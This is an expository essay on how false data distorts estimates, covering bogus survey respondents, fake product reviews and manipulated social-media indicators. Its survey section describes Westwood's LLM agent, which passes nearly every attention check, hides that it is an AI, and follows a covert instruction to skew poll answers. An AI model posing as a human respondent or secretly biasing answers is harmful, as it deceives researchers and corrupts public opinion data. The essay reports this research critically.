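For the second sample, the researchers also questioned people about their answers. Of the 473 who passed the first checks, 12 said they had drunk or gargled a cleaning product. When asked whether they had meant to say so, nine did not confirm it. Two of the other three said it had been an accident. The last claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

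Litman and colleagues conclude that problematic respondents made 100 percent of the reports, which is true of the second sample. In the first, which had no follow-up questions, about six people who had passed every check still reported drinking something. Finding no real case among 461 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.65 percent, or well over a million adults, so the study can't rule out that some people did it, as the researchers acknowledge. Several of them work for CloudResearch, a company that sells screened survey samples and so benefits from showing that unscreened ones are bad. Still, the 12 cases are strong evidence on their own.

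False answers also created a false correlation, because people who say yes to every question report both dangerous practices and symptoms. The CDC had found that people who reported a dangerous practice were more likely to report side effects such as irritated skin (39 percent against 16 percent), which looked like evidence of harm. In the first repeat sample, the dangerous practices explained 27 percent of the variation in symptoms among people who failed the checks, but only 3.5 percent among people who passed.

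### Who gives the false answers

Litman's team studied MTurk accounts with a record of poor answers between 2018 and 2023 and found that people were running them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Researchers have often blamed bots for bad survey data. When shown pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, 96 percent of these respondents used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team then invited respondents it suspected were bots to video interviews, and met people abroad who spoke little English and were doing surveys for the money.

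Sometimes the panel company itself supplies the false answers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, staff at two American firms, Op4G and Slice, began fabricating survey data in 2014. They paid small fees to recruits, whom they called "ants", to pose as genuine respondents, and told them how to answer the screening questions and how long to stay on a survey. The firms billed clients over $10 million for work containing false data, and in later years about 90 percent of their revenue came from such data.

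They mixed the false answers with real ones, and the scheme collapsed only when Op4G's chief operating officer exposed it, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). In June 2026 a journal retracted a study of social media support for young adults with cancer that had used the firm's data. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, threw out a survey on mindfulness and collected all the data again. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held.

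All of this is contamination rather than manipulation, because the ants had no interest in what the surveys concluded.

### A program that answers surveys

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, automated the work of answering online surveys. His 2025 paper, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes a "synthetic respondent" with two parts. One reads the survey page and fills in the answers at a human pace. The other, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. The model receives an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, along with all of that person's earlier answers. A prompt of about 500 words instructs it to answer as this person would, but gives no guidance on particular questions.

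The answers were consistent with one another. Average reported monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income group to $2,154 in the highest. An 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at their sports events because they were grown up.

Westwood then had the program answer 20 attention checks from published research, each as 300 different invented people. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. It never claimed to have visited the moon. It declined 97.7 percent of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

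These figures describe the program's answers and are little evidence of how it behaves on a web page, because Westwood saved time by running the 300 personas through the language model alone. Westwood demonstrated the whole process separately, including filling in forms on a commercial survey site. The study did not compare the answers with those of a human sample. The program named 74.8 percent of US state capitals correctly, which is more than most people could.

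A manipulator can also use the program to skew poll results. Westwood added a sentence telling it to favor one party while still reporting its persona's party truthfully. Approval of President Trump went from 34 percent to 98 percent with the Republican instruction and to zero with the Democratic one, while the mix of party affiliations stayed about the same. A pollster who weights the sample by party would therefore not notice the manipulation.

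The answers can be biased even without such an instruction. Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. The model guessed the hypothesis in 84.7 percent of trials, and the gap between the two conditions was about 24 points wider than among human respondents.

### How few false answers reverse a poll

In a poll of 1,500 people where 735 prefer candidate A and 765 prefer candidate B (49 to 51 percent), adding 31 false answers for A would put A ahead, 766 to 765. The false answers would be 2 percent of the new total. Westwood puts the cost of a completed survey at about five cents, so all 31 would cost about $1.55. At the standard payment of $1.50 each, the panel would pay the attacker $46.50.

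Westwood calculated how many false answers it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

The first of these results is less alarming than it sounds, because the polls were nearly tied. If the true split is 49 to 51, about one in five honest polls of this size shows the wrong candidate ahead by chance. People who follow polls average them because chance errors tend to cancel out, but false answers that all favor one candidate do not. Westwood simulated an attacker who adds fewer than 30 false answers to each of five polls out of ten, and this turned a narrow lead in the average into an apparent tie. By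 the arithmetic above, 30 answers move the lead by about 2 points in each corrupted poll, so the average lead moves by about 1 point.

Getting into the sample is the harder part. An open survey that anyone can reach through an advertisement does little to stop an attacker. But if a pollster invites members at random from a panel with 100,000 active accounts, an attacker who wants 2 percent of the interviews needs about 2,000 of those accounts. Each account must pass as a different person for months.

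### The reply

This gap is the main subject of Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*. The five researchers argue that Westwood and those who followed conflate three different things:

- a person who takes the survey but asks a chatbot for help, usually with the written answers
- a program that completes a survey after a person has given it the link
- a program that lives in a panel as a member, without human involvement, and takes survey after survey without being caught

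Critics say Westwood demonstrated the second, but the alarm is about the third. A well-run panel keeps a long record of each member's behavior, checks devices and looks for odd patterns across its membership, so passing one survey's questions is a small part of the problem. They also object that known methods can reduce chatbot use, and that counting suspicious answers without first applying those methods will exaggerate the problem. They complain that Westwood withheld the code, and they fear that talk of an existential threat will divert money from the real difficulties and damage the reputation of methods that are mostly safe.

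The reply's authors have a stake in this, which they declare. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and David Rothschild used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors posted it unchanged.

Their first objection is right, and Westwood partly concedes it, writing that attackers would have to create accounts and be sampled. The complaint about the code is weaker. Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey site, because these could help fraudsters.

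Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, invited Westwood to run the program against Prolific's checks. Westwood turned down an offer to collaborate on a Prolific study and objects that Prolific won't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

### What researchers have found in live panels

Survey respondents commonly get help from chatbots. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34 percent of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for written answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Westwood and Frederick (2026) audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting. These are poor evidence of autonomous agents, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer leaves the same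 traces.

Reaction times have not proved a reliable way to detect bots either. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, ran a task on Prolific in which 39 people responded to a target after a cue. Human reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, and each time tends to be similar to the one before. Several participants' times lacked some of these features and looked more like random numbers from a bell curve, so the researchers suspected bots. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with those from a similar offline task and found the suspicion unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but also posted videos of bots completing three such tasks. Bots can therefore complete these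 tasks, but nobody has shown that any were in the Prolific sample.

Gordon and colleagues looked for agents directly. They found signs of AI-written text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in 16 percent of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The flagged responses were worse than people's, while real chatbots' responses were better, so Gordon suspects the flagged ones came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. The participants all had good records, which probably lowered the count.

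The best evidence comes from a group without that conflict. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on commercial AI agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed, then used them in a survey on seven platforms.

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
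|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

A failure doesn't prove that the respondent is an agent. Research assistants supervised the people tested in person, but people at home may look up answers or paste text. The figures in the middle of the table therefore probably overstate the number of agents, and Prolific's rate is not statistically distinguishable from that of the supervised group.

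They could also be too low if better agents slipped through. To find out, Zhang and colleagues had outside experts build agents to beat the survey. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew all five tests and could practice on them, built an agent that was never caught, although it didn't attempt one of them, a standard bot check that websites use. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

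Zhang and colleagues infer from the cost that such agents are rare, and Gordon likewise argues that survey fraud isn't profitable on a well-run platform. This is a good argument about people who want the payment, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to move the poll. At 6.23 dollars each, 31 false answers cost 193 dollars, which is trivial for a campaign or a foreign government, and running costs are likely to fall. A good panel is protected from manipulators instead by the difficulty of getting enough accounts and learning the tests. None of the live studies reports an agent pushing answers in a chosen direction, though none was designed to look for one.

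### Remedies and their costs

Recruiting from random addresses does the most to keep attackers out, because they can't choose to be invited. It is slower and more expensive than buying an opt-in sample. Pew says that opt-in polls can do about as well as traditional ones for elections, so the extra money is best spent on measuring rare opinions and behaviors, where $h$ is small and bogus respondents can account for the entire result. Random recruiting can't stop a genuine panel member from asking a chatbot for the answers.

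Checking identity documents makes it harder to open many accounts, but it also deters people from taking surveys on sensitive topics. Westwood notes that the person who shows the document may not be the one who answers. A member could verify an account and then hand it over to a program.

Harder test questions cost little to add, but they also remove people with less education or weaker English, who belong in a poll of the whole population. Monitoring how people type and move the mouse avoids this problem but takes away some of their privacy. In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several imperfect checks and warn that blocking copy and paste can shut out people who use assistive technology.

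The only agent that beat Zhang's tests came from someone who had seen them, so the researchers advise changing the tests regularly. Prolific has a similar reason to keep its detector private, as Google had for its list of flu queries, but in both cases secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the system works.

The cheapest way to check a surprising survey result is to ask the same respondents again and request details, as Litman's team did with people who reported drinking cleaning products.

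## Fake reviews and estimates of product quality

Sellers care far more about their star ratings than most survey respondents care about a poll's result. Buyers can't judge most products before paying, so they rely on earlier buyers' reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, an advocacy group, cites studies in which reviews weighed heavily in the decisions of about 70 percent of consumers. No statistical office later publishes a product's true quality, so the closest substitute is the opinion of later, honest buyers.

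### From stars to rankings

The usual estimate of quality is the mean of the star ratings. Suppose a product has 50 reviews averaging 3.8 stars, and the seller wants 4.3. The 50 reviews add up to 190 stars, so after $n$ false five-star reviews the average is

$$\frac{190 + 5n}{50 + n}$$

A seller whose product averages 3.8 stars across 50 reviews needs 36 fake five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.3. Because no rating can exceed five stars, a single fake review would raise it by only about 0.02. In general, lifting $N$ reviews from an average of $m$ to a target $T$ takes $N(T-m)/(5-T)$ five-star reviews, so a product with the same average and 500 reviews would need 358. Honest reviews reverse the effect slowly. If 100 honest buyers rate the first product at 3.8 on average after the 36 fake reviews, its average falls only to 4.03.

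Shopping sites probably also use ratings and review counts to rank their search results. A product that ranks higher gets more buyers, who write more reviews, so a false rating can lead to real sales and real reviews, which is another example of reflexive feedback. Software also estimates sentiment (how favorable the writer sounds) from the text of reviews, and language models summarize hundreds of reviews in a paragraph for shoppers or for AI assistants that shop for them.

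### Hotels and restaurants

Fake reviews are hard to study because the good ones look real. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared two travel sites instead of trying to identify individual fakes. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at that hotel through the site in the past six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a hotel night and leaving a credit card record. In October 2011, the researchers collected the reviews of 2,931 US hotels that appeared on both sites.

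TripAdvisor's reviewers gave lower ratings on average (3.52 stars, against 3.95 on the other site), but this could just mean that the two sites attract different people. So the researchers asked whether the gap between the sites was different for hotels with more reason to cheat. A fake review benefits one hotel, but its exposure can hurt every hotel under the same owner, so an independent hotel whose owner has no others has the least to lose. For example, after an executive at one Irish hotel solicited reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning badge on that hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group.

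The share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owners had multiple properties. At 120 reviews each, an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, enough to raise its average by just under a tenth of a star.

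The researchers also found signs of sabotage. A hotel within half a kilometer of an independent, small-owner competitor had about six more one- and two-star reviews out of 120 than a hotel with no other hotel nearby.

TripAdvisor's users may like small independent hotels more than Expedia's do, which could also explain the five-star result. That result shrank by about half once the researchers controlled for things like the hotel's age, class and location, and differences they couldn't measure might shrink it further. Users' tastes are a much less plausible explanation for the sabotage result, which changed little with the controls. Travelers would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, and dislike it more on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. The method only detects differences between hotels, so it would miss cheating that was equally common everywhere. Mayzlin and colleagues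 could not measure the effect on bookings.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied fake reviews using the restaurant reviews that Yelp's algorithm had filtered out as suspicious, about 16 percent of the total. These were more extreme than the rest, in both directions. Restaurants got more fake favorable reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, committed less review fraud. When competition increased, restaurants received more fake unfavorable reviews.

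A filtered review is one that Yelp's algorithm flagged as suspicious, and it may not be fake. If the algorithm tends to flag extreme reviews, we learn little from finding that filtered reviews are extreme. Luca and Zervas avoided this problem with a second dataset of businesses that Yelp caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, and it supported their main results.

### Buying five stars on Facebook

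He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly observed purchases of fake reviews. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 review requests per day in each.

The seller posted a photo and some search words. The reviewer used them to find the product on Amazon, bought it, ideally waited ten days, and posted five stars with a long text and some pictures. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labeled the review a "Verified Purchase". The purchase requirement that made Expedia reviews hard to fake was not much of an obstacle here, since a refund costs the seller far less than the full price.

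Suppose a product sells for $P$ dollars and costs $M$ to make. Sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission together take about 17.5 percent of the price when the commission is 8 percent. One fake review then costs

$$M + 0.175\,P$$

plus any extra cash for the reviewer, which came with only about 15 percent of the products and averaged $6.24. For a 25-dollar product that costs 15 dollars to make, a review costs $19.37. An ordinary sale earns 25 − 15 − 2 = 8 dollars, so a review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost 20 dollars to make, it would take 8.1. Fraud is most profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price, and these are often the worse ones. The 36 reviews from the example above would cost about 700 dollars, or the profit on some 87 sales.

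This also explains why He and colleagues never saw a seller buying bad reviews for a competitor. The seller would have to buy the competitor's product at full price, and the customers put off by the reviews would spread out among many other products. Posting a bad review on TripAdvisor was free, and a traveler who avoided one hotel could easily choose the one next door.

Each week from October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random, collecting about 1,500 products in total. The median product had been on Amazon for five months. The average rating was 4.4, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier fake review campaigns might already have inflated it. Sales had typically been falling for several weeks. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, which fits what the other two studies found about chains.

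### What happened to ratings and sales

After recruiting began, the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 but started to fall within two weeks. The number of reviews per week nearly doubled, and in the first two weeks the products moved about a third closer to the top of Amazon's search results. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20.

A sales increase of four units a week is weak evidence that the reviews persuaded anyone to buy. The products had been getting about six reviews a week, so the recruited reviewers' own purchases could account for much of the increase. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time.

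In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which happened to give the researchers a better test. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then with 1,307 whose sellers had started at other times. The 74 products got little or no boost in reviews. Sellers in both groups had refunded reviewers for buying the product, so the effects of those purchases should roughly cancel out.

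Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The rank number of the unlucky products rose by about 22 percent as their sales kept slipping, while that of the others fell by about 16 percent. Taken together, the reviews made the rank number about 31 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error running from about 14 to 45 percent. (He and colleagues report the effect as 45.5 percent, but that is how much *higher* the number would have been without the reviews.)

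The purge coincided with the first COVID-19 lockdowns in the United States, when demand for many goods swung wildly. The comparison removes shocks that hit all products alike, but not those that hit only some kinds. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, they found no effect, even though April was also an unusual month. So I would guess that the reviews did increase sales, but 74 products are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

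After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent, and the average rating fell below its level before the campaign. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than 20 percent of new ratings were one-star two months later. These results don't fit very well with some economic models, which predict that the sellers of the best products buy the most reviews because they gain the most from being discovered. Fake reviews would then work as advertising and might even help buyers. Some of the one-star reviews may have come from people trying to lower an inflated average, but even they had presumably expected a better product.

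Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of these products, compared with 23 percent for competitors. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days and the median campaign lasted six days, so the sellers had already made their extra sales.

### Finding cheats through shared reviewers

The traditional way to detect fake reviews is to look at the wording. In one experiment that Mayzlin and colleagues describe, computer scientists paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that real reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. But the hired writers had never visited the hotels. A hotel employee would know the layout, and any faker who learns about this difference can add details about the rooms.

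He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, looked for products that buy reviews rather than for fake reviews. They used the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competitors, and proceeded as follows:

1. List everyone who reviewed each product.
2. Link two products if at least one person reviewed both.
3. Give each product scores that describe its place in the resulting network.
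4. Train a classifier on 80 percent of the products, telling it which ones bought reviews, and test it on the other 20 percent.

The two most useful scores were the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among a product's neighbors that are themselves linked. Suppose a kettle is linked by shared reviewers to four other products, which form six pairs. If the reviewers are ordinary customers, one may also have reviewed a tent and another a lamp, but nobody reviewed both, so few of the pairs are linked. If the reviewers came from a Facebook group, they have all been reviewing the same promoted products, and perhaps five of the six pairs are linked, for a coefficient of 0.83.

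Eigenvector centrality is high for products that are linked to other products with high centrality:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of product $i$, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if products $i$ and $j$ share a reviewer and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the scores from growing without limit. One can compute the scores by setting them all to 1, replacing each with the sum of its neighbors' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the scores stop changing.

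The table compares classifiers that used different kinds of information. The AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random product whose seller buys reviews as more suspicious than a random product whose seller doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | AUC | Review buyers caught | Honest products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 0.890 | 79.7% | 83.9% |
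| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.874 | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Words of the reviews | 0.857 | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The network performs only slightly better, so the main argument for it is that it is hard to evade. A seller can easily reword reviews or spread them out over time. But to stay out of the cluster, a seller who needs 36 reviews would have to find 36 people who haven't reviewed for other cheating sellers, and most people willing to write fake reviews do it repeatedly. Brand-new accounts have no such history, but platforms already treat them with suspicion. An operator could still evade the method by building up a large stock of plausible accounts and using each one once, which is a Sybil attack with a higher cost per identity.

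False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. The network classifier wrongly flagged 16 percent of the products that had not bought reviews, and over a third of the products in the study had bought them. If only 50 of every 1,000 products on a real site bought reviews, the classifier would catch 40 of them but also flag about 153 others, so only about one flagged product in five would have bought reviews. He and colleagues therefore suggest moving suspicious products down the search results instead of banning them. They also worry that with bans, sellers might buy fake reviews for their competitors to get them banned.

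A platform may not need a list of known cheats to find products that buy reviews. The team took all the reviews in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, covering about 65,000 products and 6.1 million reviewers, and used an algorithm to sort the products into 20 groups by their network scores and other data. Two of the groups together contained 3.4 percent of the products but about 70 percent of the suspected review buyers. However, the team identified those suspects with its own classifier, which relies heavily on the same network scores, so this is partly a check of the method against itself.

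Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) report a stronger test in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*. Their method, which uses only public data, found 92.2 percent of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. They estimate that in Amazon's reviews up to 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases belonged to a network that looked like organized recruiting. Not all of those reviews are necessarily fake, since honest customers review promoted products too, and accuracy on the 100 most suspicious bursts is weak evidence of accuracy on millions of milder cases.

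### AI-written reviews and AI readers

In September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator accused a provider of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). The service allegedly included AI-written reviews, paid reviewers recruited on Telegram, and a dashboard for managing ratings.

Sellers presumably pay people for reviews that a language model could write because a review also needs an account and, on some sites, a purchase. The cost formula for Amazon has no term for writing, since nearly everything the seller pays goes on the product and the fees. AI text therefore changes little on sites that require a purchase. It matters more where anyone can post, as on TripAdvisor in 2011, because there the writing was most of the work. It also makes fake reviews even harder to detect from their wording, because a model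 can write 36 reviews in 36 styles and include details such as room layouts, but it does not hide the network of shared reviewers.

AI systems now read reviews too. If a system summarizes what reviewers mention most often, fake reviews can cause it to omit a complaint without anyone deleting the complaint itself. Suppose 20 of our product's 50 honest reviewers, or 40 percent, say that the strap breaks. A summary would surely include that. The 36 fake reviews lower the share to 23 percent, and the summary might lead with the praise instead.

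Many shoppers skip to the one-star reviews. An AI assistant could be more thorough, reading all 86 reviews and checking what else each reviewer has posted. Or it could pick the top search result with more than four stars, and a seller who manipulates the ranking would then deceive every customer who delegates the choice to it. What the assistant does depends on how the company builds it. If many assistants choose by the same rule, each fake review brings in more sales, so buying one becomes worthwhile for products with thinner margins.

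### The law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action in February 2019 against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had bought fake reviews on Amazon. Since October 2024 an FTC rule has explicitly banned buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and the agency can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it. States had acted earlier, as in 2009, when a cosmetic surgery company agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims in New York over fake reviews of itself.

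In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020. A 2024 law banned fake reviews outright and, since April 2025, has let the CMA fine companies without going to court first. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under these powers. Between April and October 2026, it settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. These figures cover all consumer law enforcement under the new powers, so only part of them concerns reviews.

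When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that the same consumer protection rules apply to such agents as to any other product, and that companies must not mislead customers about them. It is less clear who is responsible if an agent recommends a product without detecting that its reviews were bought.

Amazon sued more than 10,000 moderators of Facebook groups that brokered reviews, according to *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021). Facebook periodically deleted such groups in 2020, but new ones soon replaced them. Osborne describes sellers still soliciting five-star reviews on Facebook in October 2026.

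Sherry He and colleagues propose reducing what sellers gain from fake reviews. The products in their study still ranked high in Amazon's search results two months after the fake review campaigns ended, even though Amazon had deleted many of the reviews that helped them rise. If Amazon lowered a product's ranking whenever it deleted that product's fake reviews, the seller would gain nothing from the 19 dollars it paid for each one.

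## Social media posts as a measure of mood in markets and the economy

Economists and traders try to measure the mood of an economy or market by adding up social media posts about grocery bills, layoffs or a company's prospects. They use that measure to estimate inflation, unemployment or share prices before better information arrives.

### Nowcasting inflation from Reddit

*Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (Boss, Longo and Onorante, 2025) uses posts from 2012 to 2023 on r/europe, Reddit's largest community for European news. The researchers kept 4,825 posts that contained words such as "inflation" or "price" and 1,934 that contained words such as "unemployment" or "job". A language model, Llama 3, labeled each post up, down or neutral, depending on where it suggested inflation or unemployment was heading. The researchers labeled a tenth of the posts by hand to check the model.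 On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored about 0.71 for inflation and 0.75 for unemployment, while dictionary-based methods scored 0.34 at best.

The comments under a post can change its label. Count up as 1, down as −1 and neutral as 0. If $S$ is the post's own label and $C_1, \dots, C_J$ are the labels of its $J$ comments, the post's score is

$$L = \frac{S + \sum_{j=1}^{J} C_j}{J+1}$$

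In the version that worked best for inflation, a post counts as up if $L$ is above 0.3, as down if it is below −0.3, and otherwise as neutral. Adding up each day's labels and averaging over the past 60 days gives a daily index $x$. In its simplest form, the nowcast is then

$$y_t = c + \alpha\, y_{t-1} + \beta \sum_{i=0}^{k} w_i\, x_{s-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is inflation in month $t$, $s$ is the last day of that month, and the weights $w_i$, which add up to 1, determine how much each day counts. Without the Reddit term, the model is an autoregression, which estimates this month's inflation from last month's alone.

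The table shows each method's root mean squared error from 2018 to 2023, divided by that of the autoregression. Inflation swaps are contracts whose prices reflect what traders expect inflation to be.

| Target | Best Reddit index | Best newspaper index | Best inflation swap | Oil price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Food price inflation | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
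| Unemployment | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment under age 25 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Using Reddit posts reduced the error by 28 percent for inflation and 17 percent for unemployment, although the unemployment gain on this measure could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came during the pandemic and the high inflation that followed. Choi and Varian found a similar pattern for car sales, where searches helped most in the recession.

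These figures probably overstate the index's accuracy. Boss and colleagues built 120 versions of the index and reported, for each target, the one with the lowest error in the test years. A forecaster in 2018 could not have known which version that would be, and some of its advantage must be luck.

The comments changed the labels of 11 percent of the inflation posts and 15 percent of the unemployment posts. Of the 527 inflation posts whose labels changed, only 10 switched between up and down, and the rest moved into or out of neutral. The best version for every target used comments, but there were many more versions with comments than without, so one of them could more easily come out best by luck, which weakens the evidence that comments help. Versions without comments differ only in how many days they average over, while versions with comments also differ in their threshold, which comments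 they count and whether they use readers' votes.

### What false comments could do

Boss and colleagues did not test how false comments affect the index. Their data included comments from whatever bots were active on r/europe between 2012 and 2023, so the index was useful despite them. Nobody knows how well it would work if someone tried to manipulate it.

The scoring rule gives a rough idea of how many false comments it would take to move the index. Inflation posts drew between six and seven direct comments on average. Suppose a neutral post has six neutral comments. Three false "up" comments raise $L$ to 3/10, which is exactly the threshold, and a fourth raises it to 4/11, or 0.36, so the post counts as up. In 60 days r/europe had about 66 posts on inflation. Forty false comments could change ten such posts from neutral to up, which would move the index 15 percent of the way from all posts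 being neutral to all posts being up. How much the inflation estimate would change depends on $\beta$, which the researchers don't report.

A false post would take less effort, since each one adds a full point to that day's total. But honest commenters could vote it back to neutral, and moderators could delete it. Counting comments makes the index harder to corrupt with false posts, but it also lets manipulators corrupt the index through the comments themselves.

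The damage would not last long. The first official estimate of euro-area inflation comes out around the end of the month, so a forecaster would see the error within weeks. The unemployment figure comes out about a month later.

Those 40 comments wouldn't have to convince anybody, because a comment at the bottom of an old thread counts in full even if no human ever reads it. This kind of false volume distorts the estimate of inflation without changing inflation itself. A false post that readers believe, however, may lead them to act on it and change what the forecaster is estimating. If that is a share price, comparing the estimate with the price won't reveal the lie until the price has recovered.

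### Lies that readers believed

On April 23, 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the fall took three minutes, while *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it took 60 seconds.

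The attackers needed only one post because traders trusted the account. An index that averages thousands of posts would hardly have registered the tweet itself, but it would have registered the alarmed posts of everyone who believed it. No bot filter would have removed those posts, because real people wrote them.

Paid articles about small companies work more slowly. Seeking Alpha, a website where independent contributors write about shares, had more than nine million visitors a month in 2014. A public relations firm offered to pay one contributor, Rick Pearson, to promote certain companies with false information without disclosing the payment. Pearson pretended to accept, collected more than a hundred such articles by other writers, and gave the evidence to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

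Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, obtained 171 of these paid articles, by 20 authors about 47 companies. They compared them with 334 unpaid articles by the same authors, so that differences in style and reputation would largely cancel out. In the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose by over 50 percent more after a paid article than after an unpaid one, and the share price became about 40 percent more volatile. The smallest companies' share prices rose by an average of 8 percent over six months, but within a year they had fallen to 2.5 percent below where they started. Large companies' prices did not react.

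"Fake" here means that the writer hid the payment and intended to mislead, though the article might still be roughly right. Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News* reports that, according to the SEC, more than 250 articles falsely stated that nobody had paid the writer. But the SEC did not allege any misstatements about the companies themselves in the cases it brought in April 2017, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In “Trolling-Type” Scheme* (2017). Some articles were still plainly wrong. One from September 2013 praised a new drug delivery technology at Biozone, a company that had stopped working on it in mid-2012, according to a later SEC lawsuit.

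The effect on prices is less certain than the effect on trading. The companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the articles. Kogan and colleagues tried to control for this, but a sample of 47 small companies limits how well they could. Advisor Perspectives (2018) describes a study that found no difference between price reactions to fake articles and those to a matched control sample, over either short or long periods. The companies in that study were also tiny, with an average market value of $41.3 million, so company size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

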